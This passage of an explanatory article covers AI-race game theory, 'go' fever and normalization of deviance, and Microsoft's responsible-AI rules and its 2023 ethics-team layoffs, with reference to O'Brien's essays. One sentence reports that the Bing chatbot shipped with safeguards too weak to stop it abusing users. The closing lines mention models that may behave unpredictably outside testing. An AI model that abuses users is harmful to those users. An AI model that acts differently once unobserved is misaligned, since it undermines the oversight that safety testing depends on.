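| **A releases at once** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. A therefore rushes either way, and so does B. Both end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3.

Suppose rushing ahead of a careful rival brings lawsuits and bad publicity, which reduce the payoff from 4 to 2. Each company then prefers to test if the other tests, but still prefers to rush if the other rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a stag hunt has two equilibria, and that the players will choose the better one if each is assured that the other will too.

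O'Brien's subtitle fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but the two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, self-regulation is "meaningless" because each company gains by breaking a promise to test, so only a law with penalties will help. Self-regulation could work in a stag hunt, where a promise that rivals can check may be enough.

A more formal model, in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), gives some support to the pessimistic view. Several players develop a risky technology for use in a contest with one another, and each decides how tightly to restrict it. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but the technology less powerful. In any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all the players adopt the same level of restrictions, so a company that worried far more about catastrophe than its rivals would end up no more careful than they were.

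Real companies do not always act so uniformly. Microsoft lost a sale by turning down the Californian police request for facial recognition before any law required it to. But Smith had called for regulation in 2018 partly to spare companies that choice, which is close to O'Brien's point.

### "Go" fever

In March 2024 O'Brien turned from competition to what happens inside organisations with "AI, 'go' fever, and normalization of deviance", whose subtitle likens the technology industry to "NASA in its darkest hours". Go fever is the urge to launch on schedule despite known problems. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

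Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to contain hot gas completely. The gas damaged them on several flights, but the shuttle came home safely each time. Engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to consider it tolerable, and let the shuttle fly again. Each decision looked reasonable next to the one before, and they came to treat a fault that the original design did not allow as an acceptable risk, until a seal failed on an unusually cold morning.

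Normalization of deviance, in which people stop seeing a risk, differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the Nash essay, in which a company may know the risk but take it because its rivals will. A law that binds every company would ease the pressure to rush, but someone inside each company would still have to notice the warning signs and be able to stop a launch. No one has described O'Brien's old post at Microsoft as having the power to stop a launch.

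The comparison with NASA applies only to AI companies that have a standard to drift from. NASA's engineers had a clear one, that gas should not reach the seals, and could measure how far they had strayed from it.

The most recent essay in a November 2025 copy of the newsletter's archive is from 13 December 2024 and is about the public's loss of trust in the news media. No work of his from 2025 or 2026 has turned up.

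### Microsoft's rules after O'Brien

Microsoft did write such standards. O'Brien had forecast more internal AI policies in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019, and he proved right on bias and transparency. In June 2022 Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for its own product teams. It divides the six AI principles into seventeen goals. For instance, teams must assess a system's likely impact early in its development and check whether it works as well for some groups of people as for others. They must also design certain systems so that users stay aware of automation bias, O'Brien's favourite warning.

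O'Brien had also expected a Microsoft policy specifically on predictive policing, but no published one has turned up. The sensitive-uses review would presumably cover predictive policing software, since it can affect a person's legal position, but outsiders can learn less from a case-by-case review than from a written policy.

In March 2023, Microsoft dismissed its entire ethics and society team as part of job cuts that affected 10,000 employees, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, but current and former employees told Platformer that the company no longer had a dedicated team to tie its AI principles closely to product design. No source places O'Brien on the ethics and society team.

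Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting the principles into practice. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*, the company also thanked the team for its "trailblazing work", and a former member said the team had "created rules where there were none". The reply does not fully answer the complaint, because a company can have more people responsible for ethics and still lose the specialists who knew how to turn a principle into a design.

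The timing made the cut look worse. Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) acknowledged that large technology companies were all laying off staff and that jobs that seemed redundant were an obvious target. But Microsoft had just released its Bing chatbot with safeguards too weak to stop it from abusing users, and was already racing to put similar technology into its other products. O'Brien wrote about this kind of haste a year later.

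The Office of Responsible AI has since become the centre of this work. Natasha Crampton has led it since 2019, and was previously lead counsel to Aether, according to ChIPs Network. Mike Jackson, the office's head of governance, is also an associate general counsel, according to the list of conference speakers in Seattle University's *Governing AI*. Lawyers came to run much of Microsoft's programme, although O'Brien had argued that companies could not leave ethical questions to their lawyers. The programme does extend well beyond legal advice. The office also took on part of O'Brien's former role, working with people outside the company on laws and norms for AI.

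Microsoft now reports on this work every year. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the second in the series, states that building trustworthy AI is good for business, but some companies' fear of going first suggests that this is not always true.

The problems had also changed by 2026. O'Brien had mostly warned about faulty software and the people who trusted it. In September of that year, the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* profiled Steph Ballard, a graduate who works on the danger that increasingly capable models will begin to behave unpredictably once they leave the test environment.
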